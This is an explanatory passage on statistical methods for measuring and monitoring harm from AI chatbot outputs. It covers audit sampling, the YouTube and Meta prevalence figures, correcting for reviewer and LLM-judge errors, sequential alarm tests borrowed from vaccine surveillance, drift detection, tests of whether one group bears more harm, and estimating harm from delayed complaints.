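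This problem also occurs with real data. Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, tested several ways of choosing which cases to label, using half of the card-payment data from the earlier experiments. Of these 142,404 payments, 223 were fraudulent. With 2.5 per cent of the payments labelled, the nominal 95 per cent intervals contained the true fraud rate in 92 per cent of runs with uniform random sampling, but in 82, 65 and 63 per cent with three methods that used a predictor to choose the payments. The 63 per cent was for prediction-powered active testing, which corrected the stand-in labels in an earlier example. Its estimates are unbiased, but the interval around any one of them can still miss the true rate.

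Wu and colleagues suspect the cause was a few frauds that looked safe. The predictor gave 39 of the 223 frauds a fraud probability below 1 per cent, so the methods seldom selected them. A run that missed them all produced an estimate that was too low and an interval that was too narrow.

On seven other datasets, the intervals had close to 95 per cent coverage. The paper's own method, which uses a predictor to choose cases, was more precise than uniform sampling on five of the seven. One of the two exceptions was a survey that asked Americans whether they had ever lost money to an online scam.

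### Where to send the next reviewers

*Neyman allocation*, the standard rule for dividing a sample, makes each group's share proportional to N × √(p × (1 − p)). In the example, this would move about 450 audits from the high-scored to the low-scored group but reduce the standard error only from 360 to 351. Cutting the standard error to 180 would take about 19,000 audits.

Dividing the low-scored group again could help more. Suppose the scores can pick out 90,000 of its outputs that contain 405 of its 495 harms. With three groups and the best allocation, 5,000 audits would give a standard error of about 250. But reviewers would read about 2,540 of the remaining 900,000 outputs and would probably find no harm. By the 3/n rule, that group could still contain more than 1,000 harms. Better scores therefore improve the estimate faster than they reduce the upper limit, so a company that needs assurance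 about the low-scored outputs has to read more of them.

### How online platforms sample views

YouTube, Meta and Pinterest use random samples to estimate *prevalence*, the share of views that go to content that breaks their rules. Dobi and colleagues explain that Pinterest does not rely on user reports because some people don't report content they went looking for, and rare categories draw too few reports to track. Across Pinterest's policies, prevalence was only weakly correlated with confirmed reports. The company labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day in each of three policy areas. It finds 6 to 11 times as many violations with the same number of labels by sampling high-scored items more heavily.

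YouTube calls its measure the Violative View Rate. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* argues that the time taken to remove a video is a poor guide to its effect, because one video may get 100 views in a day and another thousands within hours. Barnett (2021), in *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology*, a review that Google paid for, describes how the company sorts views into four groups by risk score and a fifth for videos without a score. Each day the company samples thousands of views and has people check the videos. It adjusts the sample sizes daily, based on the violation rates of the previous 90 days. It waits 14 days after the end of a quarter to calculate the rate, which leaves time to correct mistakes.

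| Quarter | Views that broke YouTube's rules | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2020 | 0.19 per cent | ±0.015 points |
| Q2 2020 | 0.20 per cent | ±0.015 points |
| Q3 2020 | 0.17 per cent | ±0.010 points |
| Q4 2020 | 0.18 per cent | ±0.010 points |
| Q1 2021 | 0.18 per cent | ±0.010 points |

Barnett also worked through a hypothetical day with 4,000 sampled views and a true rate of 0.20 per cent. The standard error was 0.054 percentage points, more than a quarter of the rate. Averaging 91 such days would give a margin of error of about 0.011 points, close to the published one. Splitting the four scored groups into eight reduced the daily standard error only to 0.052 points, because the new groups did not differ much in risk.

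Published rates can also change when the rules do. Google's *Transparency Report* notes that the YouTube rate will rise if the guidelines expand to cover new kinds of content. According to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, stricter rules on online gambling raised the rate slightly in 2025.

Meta's figures show that many things can affect a prevalence estimate. The table draws on Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*, Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) and Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

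| Content | Change in prevalence (per cent) | Meta's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Violent and graphic, Facebook | 0.06–0.07 to 0.09, end of 2024 to Q1 2025 | More sharing of such content, and efforts to reduce mistaken removals |
| Violent and graphic, Facebook | 0.19–0.20 to 0.15–0.16, Q3 to Q4 2025 | Adjustments to automatic detection |
| Violent and graphic, Facebook | 0.15–0.16 to 0.20–0.21, Q4 2025 to Q2 2026 | Real-world events |
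| Nudity and sexual activity, Facebook | 0.10–0.11 to 0.07–0.08, Q4 2025 to Q2 2026 | Language models that closed gaps in enforcement |
| Nudity and sexual activity, Instagram | 0.06–0.07 to 0.09–0.11, Q3 to Q4 2025 | Changes to reviewer training and procedures |

In the last row, the measured rate rose by about half because reviewers had begun to label the samples differently. The fall in nudity on Facebook may also be partly due to a change in measurement. Meta announced in March 2026 that its next reports would reflect the use of AI tools in measuring prevalence, so the method may have changed in the same period as the enforcement.

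### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

Two figures describe how often a reviewer is right. *Sensitivity* is the share of harmful outputs that the reviewer flags, and *specificity* is the share of harmless outputs that the reviewer passes. Together with the harm rate, they determine how many outputs the reviewer flags:

share flagged = harm rate × sensitivity + (1 − harm rate) × (1 − specificity)

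Solving for the harm rate gives a correction that statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

harm rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose 0.1 per cent of 1,000,000 outputs are harmful, and a reviewer has a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 99 per cent. The reviewer flags 900 of the 1,000 harmful outputs and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Only 8 per cent of the flagged outputs are harmful, and the uncorrected rate of 1.089 per cent is about eleven times the true rate. The correction recovers the true rate: (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / 0.89 = 0.001.

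When harm is rare, small errors in the assumed specificity can greatly distort the corrected estimate. If the company assumed a specificity of 99 per cent but the true figure were 98.9, it would estimate a harm rate of 0.21 per cent, twice the true rate. If the true figure were 99.1, the estimate would be negative. To know the specificity to within 0.1 percentage points, the company would have to check the reviewer's verdicts on about 38,000 harmless outputs.

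The estimate of 1,295 harms was calculated as if reviewers made no mistakes. Reviewers with a specificity of 99 per cent would have wrongly flagged about 40 of the 4,000 low-scored outputs. Each would have counted as 247.5 harms, adding almost 10,000 to the total. Experts can remove these false alarms with little work by rechecking every flagged output, of which there would be fewer than 150 in this case. To estimate how many harms reviewers missed, the experts also have to recheck a random sample of the outputs that reviewers passed.

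These checks need to cover the same mix of outputs as the audit. Dobi and colleagues draw theirs from Pinterest's daily sample, because error rates measured on a convenient set may not apply to the content people see. As a rule of thumb, they apply the correction once the share of harmless items wrongly flagged exceeds about a tenth of the measured prevalence.

A correction based on audits cannot be more reliable than the verdicts it treats as true, and even experts disagree, as clinicians did when they assessed ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI.

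### When the reviewer is a language model

Companies increasingly use a language model as the reviewer, or *judge*, because it can read every output. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to such judges and added a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty about the judge's error rates. They simulated a judge that recognised 90 per cent of correct answers and 70 per cent of incorrect ones, with 1,000 answers to score and 200 checked by people. The corrected 95 per cent intervals contained the true accuracy about 95 per cent of the time. The uncorrected intervals almost never did, except at a few levels of accuracy.

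But a company that has people to check the judge could have them audit outputs directly. Lee and colleagues compared these two uses of the same human effort on Chatbot Arena, a collection of users' votes between pairs of chatbot answers. None of the seven judges they tested there was more precise after correction than the human labels alone, though on an easier benchmark the corrected judge was more precise. Their formula implies that, for rare harms, a corrected judge with equal sensitivity and specificity beats a human audit only if its error rate is lower than the harm rate. At a harm rate of 0.1 per cent, the judge has to be right about 99.9 per cent of the time.

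*Prediction-powered inference* combines the two kinds of verdict without estimating sensitivity and specificity. The judge reads all outputs, people read a random sample of them, and the sample shows how far the judge's average is off:

estimate = judge's average on all outputs − average of (judge's verdict − human verdict) on the sample

Suppose the judge makes the same mistakes as the reviewer above and flags 1.089 per cent of a million outputs. People read 5,000 of the million and find 5 harmful, while the judge flags 54 of the same 5,000. The judge overcounts by 49 in 5,000, or 0.98 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 1.089 − 0.98 = 0.109 per cent.

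However, the 5 harms alone would have given an estimate of 0.1 per cent with less uncertainty. The standard error of the combined estimate is 0.141 percentage points, compared with 0.045 for the human verdicts alone, according to the variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026). The number of false flags in a sample of 5,000 typically varies by about 7 and the number of harms by about 2, so subtracting the judge's errors adds more noise than it removes.

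A tuned version, called PPI++, avoids this by giving the judge less influence:

estimate = human average on the sample + λ × (judge's average on all outputs − judge's average on the sample)

If λ is 0, the estimate does not use the judge, and if λ is 1, it is the plain version. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the judge is biased. In the example, the best λ is about 0.08, roughly the share of the judge's flags that are right. This lowers the standard error from 0.045 to 0.043 points, the same reduction as having people read about 400 more outputs. A judge with a specificity of 99.99 per cent would cut the variance as much as having people read five times as many outputs.

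Even the weaker judge can help decide which outputs people should read. If the company audits flagged and unflagged outputs separately and divides 5,000 human reviews optimally between them, the standard error falls to about 0.018 points. Reviewers would probably find no harm in the roughly 3,800 unflagged outputs they read, so the company should use the 3/n rule for that group. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) similarly recommends fewer human reviews where a judge predicts human ratings well. The reduction is greatest when the judge is reliable on some kinds of question and poor on others.

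Recent studies disagree about which correction to prefer, partly because they are based on different assumptions about the human sample. Chen and colleagues found prediction-powered inference more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction when the sample is a random part of the outputs being measured. Lee and colleagues found that prediction-powered inference becomes biased when the human labels come from a set whose rate of correct answers differs from that of the outputs being measured. The Rogan–Gladen correction remains valid in that case, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets.

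A judge's error rates on one model's outputs may not hold for another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured a judge's quality as sensitivity + specificity − 1, the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, its quality was 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for another's. Dividing by 0.09 magnifies any error elevenfold. Reusing one model's error rates for the other led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was more accurate. In Fiedler's simulations, correcting with borrowed error rates could be worse than not correcting at all.

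A company that replaces its chatbot's underlying model therefore needs new human labels for the new model's outputs. If it picks the outputs to label at random, the tuned version of prediction-powered inference is the safer choice. The company should also keep the audited outputs out of the judge's training data, since the judge would make fewer mistakes on outputs it had learned from.

### Auditing what happened after the conversation

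All these audits judge only the text of an output. An auditor with the airline's policy could have seen on 11 November 2022 that the chatbot had given Moffatt a wrong answer, but could not have known that Moffatt would pay for two flights because of it. The self-harm estimate by Mengesha and colleagues also counts only a chatbot's responses, not what happened to the users.

*Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026), a framework for testing AI therapists, separates acute crises, warning signs and actual adverse outcomes. It identifies acute crises, such as clear suicidal intent, entirely from the dialogue, and treats growing hopelessness and similar changes as warning signs of possible harm.

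Counting risky text can mislead about which users are most at risk. *Beyond Her* (2026) followed users of role-play companion chatbots for seven days. Among psychologically healthy users, 24.1 per cent of exchanges were flagged as risky, compared with 6.0 to 11.8 per cent in the groups with anxiety or other distress. The study suggests that healthy users were probably testing the chatbot's limits, while vulnerable users were more likely to encounter risky content without wanting it.

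To measure consequences, a company has to find out what happened to the people in its random sample. Suppose an airline audits a random sample of 5,000 chatbot answers about refunds and finds that 250 of them, or 5 per cent, misstate the policy. After 90 days it asks all 250 customers whether they lost money as a result, and 60 say they did. It also asks a random tenth of the 4,750 customers who got correct answers. One of those 475 misunderstood the answer and lost money, which suggests about 10 such cases among all 4,750. The airline would estimate about 70 harms, or 1.4 per cent of answers, which is less than a third of the rate of wrong answers.

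In practice many customers would not reply. If 100 of the 250 reply and 24 of them lost money, the airline might assume that the rest lost money at the same rate and estimate 60 again. But if only 20 per cent of the customers who lost money replied, the true number is 120, and if 60 per cent did, it is 40. The airline cannot tell from the replies alone which number is right. It could telephone a random 30 of the 150 who did not reply and keep trying until nearly all have answered. Each of these answers then counts as five. If 9 of the 30 lost money, the estimate is 24 + (9 × 5) = 69.

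A survey also misses people who have died or don't know they were harmed. Linked records can cover some of these people. An airline could match conversations to its own bookings and refund claims, and a health service could match conversations to hospital admissions. But matching finds only harms that leave a trace in the records, and a hospital admission does not show that a chatbot contributed to it. Matching also fails for anyone who used the chatbot without an account.

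Both methods bring back the problem of delay, and records from another organisation could take longer to arrive than the airline's own survey. This delay is easier to handle than the delay in complaints because the airline chooses the follow-up date and applies it to everyone in the sample.

Consent can also bias the sample. If harmed users are half as likely as others to let a company look at their medical records, the linked data will show about half the true rate of a rare harm. Asking for permission before the conversation prevents the outcome from influencing the answer, although people who agree may still differ from those who refuse. Contacting users can also harm them. A message about a conversation on suicide might reach a relative who shares the account, so the company may have to leave the most sensitive conversations out of its surveys and miss some of the most serious harms.

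## Detecting a rise in harm or a group that bears more of it

An audit measures the harm rate for the period it covers. A company also needs to notice quickly when the rate has risen. If it relies on complaints, the time this takes has three parts:

time to detection = time for the harm to surface + time for the report to arrive + time for enough reports to accumulate

In the bromism case, the harm took three months to surface. Moffatt asked Air Canada for a refund six days after the chatbot's answer but sent the screenshot 80 days after that request. The delay distribution covers both the time for harm to surface and the time to report it. The third part of the delay in detecting a rise depends on how many people use the AI and how many complaints it draws in a normal week.

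### How many complaints should raise an alarm

In the invented reporting triangle, a week's million answers normally draw 40 complaints, 8 of them within the first week. If the harm rate doubles and customers report as before, the company should expect 16 in the first week. Suppose it raises an alarm at 16 or more. If complaints follow a Poisson distribution, the chance of a false alarm in a normal week is 0.8 per cent, but the chance of catching the doubling is only 53 per cent. Waiting another week helps:

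| Complaints counted | Expected normally | Expected if harm doubles | Alarm at | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of catching the doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 8 | 16 | 16 | 0.8 per cent | 53 per cent |
| First two weeks | 18 | 36 | 30 | 0.6 per cent | 86 per cent |
| First two weeks, plus the first week for the next week's answers | 26 | 52 | 40 | 0.6 per cent | 96 per cent |

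The last row assumes that the fault persists into the next week. Smaller rises are much harder to detect. If harm rises by half, the same alarms catch it 16 per cent of the time after one week and about 30 per cent after two. A chatbot with a tenth of the traffic would need about ten weeks of answers to provide as much evidence as this one does in a week.

The Poisson assumption also makes the alarm look more reliable than it is. If complaints cluster so that their variance is twice their mean, the chance of 16 or more in a normal first week is 4.7 per cent under a negative binomial distribution, almost six times the Poisson figure. Even a real rise in complaints may come from publicity or an easier complaint form rather than more harm.

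### How long a window must be to contain one harm

To check whether a predictor still catches harmful outputs, a company needs at least one recent output with a harm label. Prati and de Faria give the chance that a window of recent outputs contains none. If every label takes the same time to arrive, and the company chooses outputs for labelling at random, it is:

chance of no labelled harm = (1 − harm rate × share labelled)^(window − delay)

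The window and the delay are both numbers of outputs. If the delay is as long as the window, the chance is 100 per cent. To keep it below a chosen tolerance, the company needs:

window ≥ delay + ln(1/tolerance) / (−ln(1 − harm rate × share labelled))

With a harm rate of 0.1 per cent, 10 per cent of outputs labelled and a tolerance of 5 per cent, the second term is about 3 / 0.0001, or 30,000 outputs. A chatbot that gives a million answers a week produces 30,000 in five hours, but a four-week delay adds four million. A chatbot that gives 1,000 answers a week takes more than half a year to produce 30,000, and the same delay adds only 4,000. Faster labels would help most with the first chatbot, and labelling a larger share of outputs would help most with the second.

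The same formula works for complaints if the probability that a harm is reported replaces the share labelled, since only harmful outputs matter here. If 5 per cent of harms are reported, the second term doubles to 60,000.

Harms that come in bursts need longer monitoring windows. Prati and de Faria simulated events that made up about 8 per cent of cases but arrived in clusters. In the simulation, 57.6 per cent of 60-case windows contained no events, compared with fewer than 1 per cent if the events had been independent. Some software records recall as zero for an empty window, which can set off a false alarm.

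Even a window with one labelled harm provides very little information, because the recall it gives is either 0 or 100 per cent.

### Checking every week without crying wolf

If each weekly check of new answers has a 0.8 per cent chance of a false alarm, a company that checks every week for a year has a 35 per cent chance of at least one. A *sequential test* limits the chance of a false alarm over all the checks together.

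In *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data*, Silva and Maro (2026) show how two checks can share a total false-alarm probability of 5 per cent. They consider possible side effects in the 28 days after a vaccination and in the 56 days after that. If the vaccine is harmless, each event has a one-in-three chance of occurring in the first 28 days.

1. **First check.** The analyst allows this check at most half of the 5 per cent. With four events so far, all four must fall in the first period to raise an alarm, which has a chance of (1/3)^4, or 1.2 per cent.
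2. **Second check.** Three more events arrive. The analyst now needs five of the seven in the first period. The chance of a false alarm at either check is 4.9 per cent.

Vaccine safety monitoring commonly uses the *maximised sequential probability ratio test*, or MaxSPRT. At each check, it measures how much better the data fit the most likely increased risk than no increase. For counts that follow a Poisson distribution, the measure is:

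evidence = observed × ln(observed / expected) − (observed − expected)

The evidence is zero if the observed count is no higher than expected. It is 3.1 for 16 complaints when 8 were expected, and 7.0 for 36 when 18 were expected. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* explains that the analyst calculates the alarm level before monitoring begins, using the permitted chance of a false alarm, the number of checks and the amount of data expected at each check.

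Repeatedly checking incoming data for a rise in harm is established practice in vaccine safety. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* (Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues, 2025), a review by Pfizer staff, examined 18 vaccine studies. Ten checked their data weekly and five monthly. Half used the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a US system that links vaccinations to medical records. In 2005, voluntary reports of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, increased after the launch of a meningitis vaccine, but Datalink data showed no association. That year, the data also showed a higher risk of seizures from a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox, and doctors began giving the chickenpox vaccine separately.

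The Datalink records how many people received each vaccine and does not rely on patients' complaints. Vaccines also suit the method because many side effects appear within a short, known period. Gandhi and colleagues found no study that used the method for other medicines, whose harms can take years to appear. Harm from a wrong fare also appears within a short, known period, but harm from growing dependence on a chatbot does not.

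Late data affect these tests too. Datalink studies have waited 12 weeks for late records to arrive. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers instead adjusted for past reporting delays. A company can do the same by comparing the complaints it has after two weeks with the 18 it normally has by then, rather than with the 40 it normally receives in the end.

Records can also change after a check. If one of the four events in Silva and Maro's example turns out to belong to the later period, the alarm rested on only three of the four, a result that has an 11 per cent chance without any added risk. They also simulated a test that compares counts with a known normal rate and has a nominal 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. Three events that later proved mistaken raised the actual chance from 4.8 to 17.0 per cent. Allowing for three such errors in advance brought it back to 4.7 per cent, but alarms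 took 46 per cent longer on average when no errors occurred. An AI company could make a similar allowance for complaints that prove unfounded. Genuine complaints that arrive late are easier to handle, because the analyst can add them at the next check without causing extra false alarms.

No sequential test corrects for a change in who reports or what gets recorded. When the Datalink's developers tried their method on whooping cough vaccines, the older type seemed to cause fewer seizures than the newer one, though earlier trials had suggested the opposite. According to *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, recorded seizures had been rising over time, probably because data collection had improved. The people using a product can also change. Early in the rollout of the shingles vaccine Shingrix, monitoring showed a fivefold risk of Guillain–Barré syndrome, but the increase did not last. Gandhi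 and colleagues note that early recipients tend to be at higher risk. The first users of a new chatbot may also differ from later ones.

### Why drift detectors can mistake safer outputs for a worse predictor

A company that uses a predictor to estimate harm has to watch for two changes. The AI's outputs may become more harmful, or the predictor may become worse at recognising harm. Common drift detectors, such as DDM and ADWIN, track the predictor's error rate, which mixes the two:

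error rate = harm rate × (1 − recall) + (1 − harm rate) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose a predictor has a recall of 90 per cent and a specificity of 70 per cent. If the harm rate falls from 20 to 4 per cent, the predictor's error rate rises from 26 to 29 per cent and its precision falls from 43 to 11 per cent, even though the predictor has not changed. A detector that tracks either measure could therefore raise an alarm about the predictor because the AI has become safer.

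Prati and de Faria avoid this by tracking recall and specificity separately, updating recall only when a harmful case arrives and specificity only when a harmless one does. Neither depends on the harm rate, provided that the kinds of harmful and harmless cases stay the same. In simulations with the same recall and specificity as above, changing only the harm rate raised the chance of a false alarm by up to 70 percentage points with DDM, but caused no measurable increase with separate tracking.

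This method is less reliable at detecting changes in recall when harms are rare. It detected a 20-point drop in specificity in 86 per cent of runs but an equal drop in recall in only 53 per cent. It detected the drop in recall 19 per cent of the time with about 25 harmful cases after the change, and 85 per cent of the time with about 250. At a harm rate of 0.1 per cent with 10 per cent of outputs labelled, collecting 250 labelled harms would take 2.5 million outputs. The method also gave false alarms in 68 to 99 per cent of runs on electricity and flight data in their original order, largely because the data kept changing in other ways.

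These tests used labels that arrived promptly. In *What Changed?* (2026), as in the experiment by Gomes and colleagues, late labels delayed detection of a change in the relation between inputs and labels by as long as the labels were late. They did not affect detection of changes in the inputs alone, which needs no labels.

Monitoring inputs is not an adequate substitute, though. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) describes a predictor whose precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70 while input monitors gave no reliable warning. The monitors tested 22 features at every step and produced occasional alerts even before anything had changed. An alarm based on precision went off soon after the decline began if labels were immediate, and several steps later if labels took a week. With delays of months or years, which are realistic for mental-health outcomes, it never went off during the simulation.

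### Testing whether one group bears more harm

A steady overall harm rate can hide a group that suffers far more than others. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, look for such groups by comparing a group's share of reports with its share of everyone exposed to the system. The analyst must know the group's share of exposure and choose a factor β. The test raises an alarm when there is enough evidence that the group's share of reports is more than β times its share of exposure.

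Over-representation among reports does not prove greater harm, because the group may simply report more. The two are connected through the group's *relative risk*, its harm rate divided by the average harm rate:

over-representation = relative risk × (group's reports per harm / average reports per harm)

If the analyst can assume that no group files more than b times as many reports per harm as the average, a group over-represented in the reports by a factor of at least β has a relative risk of at least β / b. For example, if b is 1.25 and β is 1.75, the relative risk is at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4, so the group suffers harm at least 40 per cent more often than average.

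A second result gives a lower limit on the group's own harm rate:

group's harm rate ≥ (β − f) / (t − f)

Here t is the reporting rate among harmed members of the group and f is the rate among unharmed members, each divided by the whole population's reporting rate. The result requires t to be larger than f. With β = 1.5, t = 2 and f = 1, at least half of the group suffered harm. For AI complaints, t would usually be far higher. Chatbot A in the earlier example drew 50 reports per million answers, and 5 per cent of its harmed users complained, so t is 1,000. Without false reports (f = 0), the same β would imply a harm rate of at least 0.15 per cent. The company can calculate this bound only if it already knows the probability that a harmed user complains.

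The test can check every report as it arrives, because it works like a series of bets that the group is over-represented by more than β. An imaginary stake starts at 1 and changes with each report:

new stake = old stake × (1 + λ × (x − β × group's share of users))

The value of x is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the size of the bet. Take a group with 10 per cent of users, β = 2 and λ = 0.5. A report from the group multiplies the stake by 1.4, and any other report multiplies it by 0.9. If 20 per cent of reports come from the group, the average multiplier is 1, so the stake doesn't tend to grow. The chance that it ever reaches 10 is then at most 1 in 10. To test 29 groups with the same total chance of a false alarm, the analyst waits for a stake of 290. If the group sends 40 per cent of reports, the stake takes about 80 reports to reach 290. The actual test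 adjusts λ as reports arrive.

Dai and colleagues compared this betting test with two tests that count a group's reports, one strict and one approximate. The strict test guarantees its false-alarm limit for any number of reports, while the approximate test does so only as the number becomes large. They ran all three on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination in 2021. They used 29 groups defined by age and sex, and a 10 per cent limit on false alarms. The table shows when each test, with β = 2, would have flagged young males.

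| Test | Males aged 18–29 | Males aged 12–17 |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate counting | 34 reports, 22 February | 256 reports, 10 May |
| Betting | 61 reports, 23 March | 241 reports, 8 May |
| Strict counting | 69 reports, 28 March | 530 reports, 30 May |

With β = 3, the betting test would have flagged the older group on 5 April and the younger one on 15 May. US regulators authorised vaccination for ages 12 to 15 only in May, which helps explain why the younger group would have been flagged later. The researchers already knew which side effect to look for. The test also compares young men with other vaccinated people, not with unvaccinated young men, so it could show who was over-represented among the reports but could not by itself show that the vaccine was the cause.

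Their second example used 2019 data on about 183,000 mortgage applicants at three large US lenders, with 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. Applicants counted as harmed if they were refused despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio. No reports existed, so the researchers simulated them under three assumptions about which refused applicants would report. The table gives averages for the betting test over 100 random orderings.

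| Refused applicants who report | Reports before first alarm, β = 1.2 | True relative risk of flagged group | Reports before first alarm, β = 1.8 | True relative risk of flagged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly those with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| All | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly those with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The betting test found groups with a clearly higher risk even when most reports came from people who had not suffered the defined harm. The strict counting test was slower, needing 1,065 to 2,002 reports with β = 1.2, while the approximate one needed only 60 to 85. However, with β = 1.6 and reports mostly from applicants with poor finances, the groups that the approximate test flagged first had an average relative risk of just 1.05.

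The mortgage results were better than the theory guarantees. Under the last reporting assumption, one group filed 2.7 times as many reports per harm as the average. For that group, an over-representation of 1.8 guarantees only that the relative risk is at least 1.8 / 2.7 = 0.67.

A change in a group's reporting can therefore produce a false alarm or hide real harm. Suppose 10 per cent of an airline chatbot's users write in French and suffer harm as often as everyone else. If a consumer group's campaign makes these users twice as likely to report harm, their share of complaints rises to 18 per cent, and a test with β = 1.75 will eventually raise an alarm. If they instead suffer harm twice as often as other users but report it half as often, they still send 10 per cent of complaints, and the test has nothing to detect. A random audit of French and other conversations would distinguish these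 cases.

The groups can also be things other than people. Dai and colleagues suggest testing batches of a medicine, and an AI company could test topics or model versions. To test model versions, it would have to compare answers of the same age.

### Signals that arrive before the labels

A language model that scores every transcript can detect a rise in harm without waiting for complaints. The judge in the audit example flags 90 per cent of harmful outputs and 1 per cent of harmless ones. At a harm rate of 0.1 per cent, it flags about 1,556 of a day's 143,000 answers, and about 1,683 if harm doubles. The daily count normally varies by about 39, so the rise would stand out within a day, whereas complaints would reveal it only after a week or two.

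A small change in how often the judge makes mistakes would also look like a rise in harm. If a new chatbot version writes in a style that makes the judge wrongly flag 1.1 per cent of harmless answers, the daily count rises by about 143, which is more than it would rise if harm doubled. An alarm from transcripts is therefore a reason to audit a random sample at once, but it doesn't measure harm.

Grouping similar conversations can reveal problems that nobody thought to score. In their 2026 proposal for public reporting systems, Dai and colleagues describe Clio, an Anthropic tool that sorts chat transcripts into clusters and has Claude label them. They also cite an analysis of Reddit posts about ChatGPT, which found that posts about therapy, companionship or emotional support increased substantially after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. Analysts could have noticed this almost as it happened,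 but without data on actual use, they could not have told from the posts how common such conversations were or whether the new model had caused the increase.

### When the labels describe a system no longer in use

Complaints keep arriving after a company fixes a fault. Suppose weeks 1 to 5 each lead to 40 complaints, and the company removes every cause of harm at the end of week 5. At that point, 68 complaints have yet to arrive. The number arriving each week falls from 40 in week 5 to 32 in week 6, then to 22, 10 and 4. Anyone counting complaints by arrival date might conclude that the fix had barely worked.

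Counting only complaints about new answers gives a faster check. The company would normally expect eight in the first week, so receiving none would be strong evidence of improvement, provided customers still report as before. A partial fix is harder to confirm. If it halves the harm, the chance of three or fewer complaints is 43 per cent, compared with 4 per cent if nothing has changed.

Awad and Sengar describe the problem of outdated labels with a ratio, the label delay divided by the time a change takes. In their artificial streams with gradual drift, the change took 10,000 cases. At a ratio of 0.25, labels arrived while the old pattern still held. At 1, they reflected a mixture of old and new, and at 2, the old pattern had disappeared before its labels came. With a sudden change, such as replacing a chatbot's model overnight, any delay of more than one case gives a ratio above 1. If an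 airline replaced its model every two months, a complaint that took 86 days, like Moffatt's, would always concern a retired version.

Labels from the retired version still show whom it harmed and how long users take to complain. They can also help estimate the new version's harm rate if the company has run both versions at the same time on random halves of its users. If users report harms from each version equally readily and quickly, the ratio of the new version's complaints to the old version's, counted for outputs of the same age, estimates the ratio of their harm rates. Multiplying that ratio by the old version's audited harm rate gives an estimate for the new version.

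Each new version also needs its own sequential test, because complaints about the old version are weak evidence about the new one. If each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and the company releases ten versions a year, the chance of at least one false alarm in the year is about 40 per cent. To keep that yearly chance at 5 per cent, the company would have to limit each test's chance of a false alarm to about 0.5 per cent, which makes real increases in harm slower to detect.

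## Combining complaints and audits into one estimate, and testing it

A company that can't afford to audit every week can use one audited week to interpret the complaints about later ones. Suppose the stratified audit that estimated 1,295 harms covered an older week of 1,000,000 chatbot answers. The waiting period for that week has ended, with 65 confirmed complaints. A recent week, also with 1,000,000 answers, has drawn 18 confirmed complaints in two weeks, and the nowcast puts its final count at 40. The harm rate for the recent week then takes three steps:

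1. **Reporting probability.** 65 / 1,295 = 5.0 per cent.
2. **Harms in the recent week.** 40 / 0.050 = about 800.
3. **Harm rate.** 800 / 1,000,000 = 0.08 per cent.

The older week's rate was 0.13 per cent, so the harm rate appears to have fallen by 38 per cent. This estimate depends on reviewers and complaint handlers using the same definition of harm, and on harmed customers being equally likely to complain in both weeks.

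### How precise the estimate is

Three sources of chance variation affect the 800, each expressed here as a share of the quantity it affects:

- **The audit.** Its standard error of 360 is 28 per cent of 1,295.
- **The recent complaints.** The nowcast's standard error of 7 covers only the complaints still to come. The final count would also vary by chance if the same number of harms happened again. Together, these give 1/√18, or 24 per cent.
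- **The older complaints.** The count of 65 has a relative standard error of 1/√65, or 12 per cent.

Independent relative errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which here gives about 39 per cent. About half of the variance comes from the audit, whose 95 per cent interval is lopsided, from 830 to 2,600 harms. Carrying that interval through the calculation gives roughly 400 to 1,900 harms for the recent week.

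The comparison between the two weeks is more precise, because an error in the audit changes both estimates by the same proportion and so cancels in their ratio. The ratio of the two weeks' harms is 40 / 65 = 0.62, with an interval of about 0.37 to 1.04. The interval just includes 1, so even if customers' willingness to complain has not changed, harm may not have fallen.

### If fewer harmed customers complain

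The company measured the reporting probability in the older week and can only assume it still holds. Other probabilities would give very different estimates from the same 40 complaints.

| Reporting probability in the recent week | Estimated harms | Harm rate | Change from the older week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 400 | 0.04 per cent | −69 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 800 | 0.08 per cent | −38 per cent |
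| 3.1 per cent | 1,290 | 0.13 per cent | None |
| 2.5 per cent | 1,600 | 0.16 per cent | +24 per cent |

A fall in the reporting rate from 5 to 3.1 per cent would explain the whole apparent improvement, so the data alone do not show whether harm fell or rose.

Mengesha and colleagues express this kind of doubt as an uncertainty factor. A factor of 2 means the analyst thinks the true value probably lies between half and twice the estimate. If we apply that factor to the reporting probability, as well as allowing for chance variation, the interval for the recent week widens to roughly 290 to 2,400 harms.

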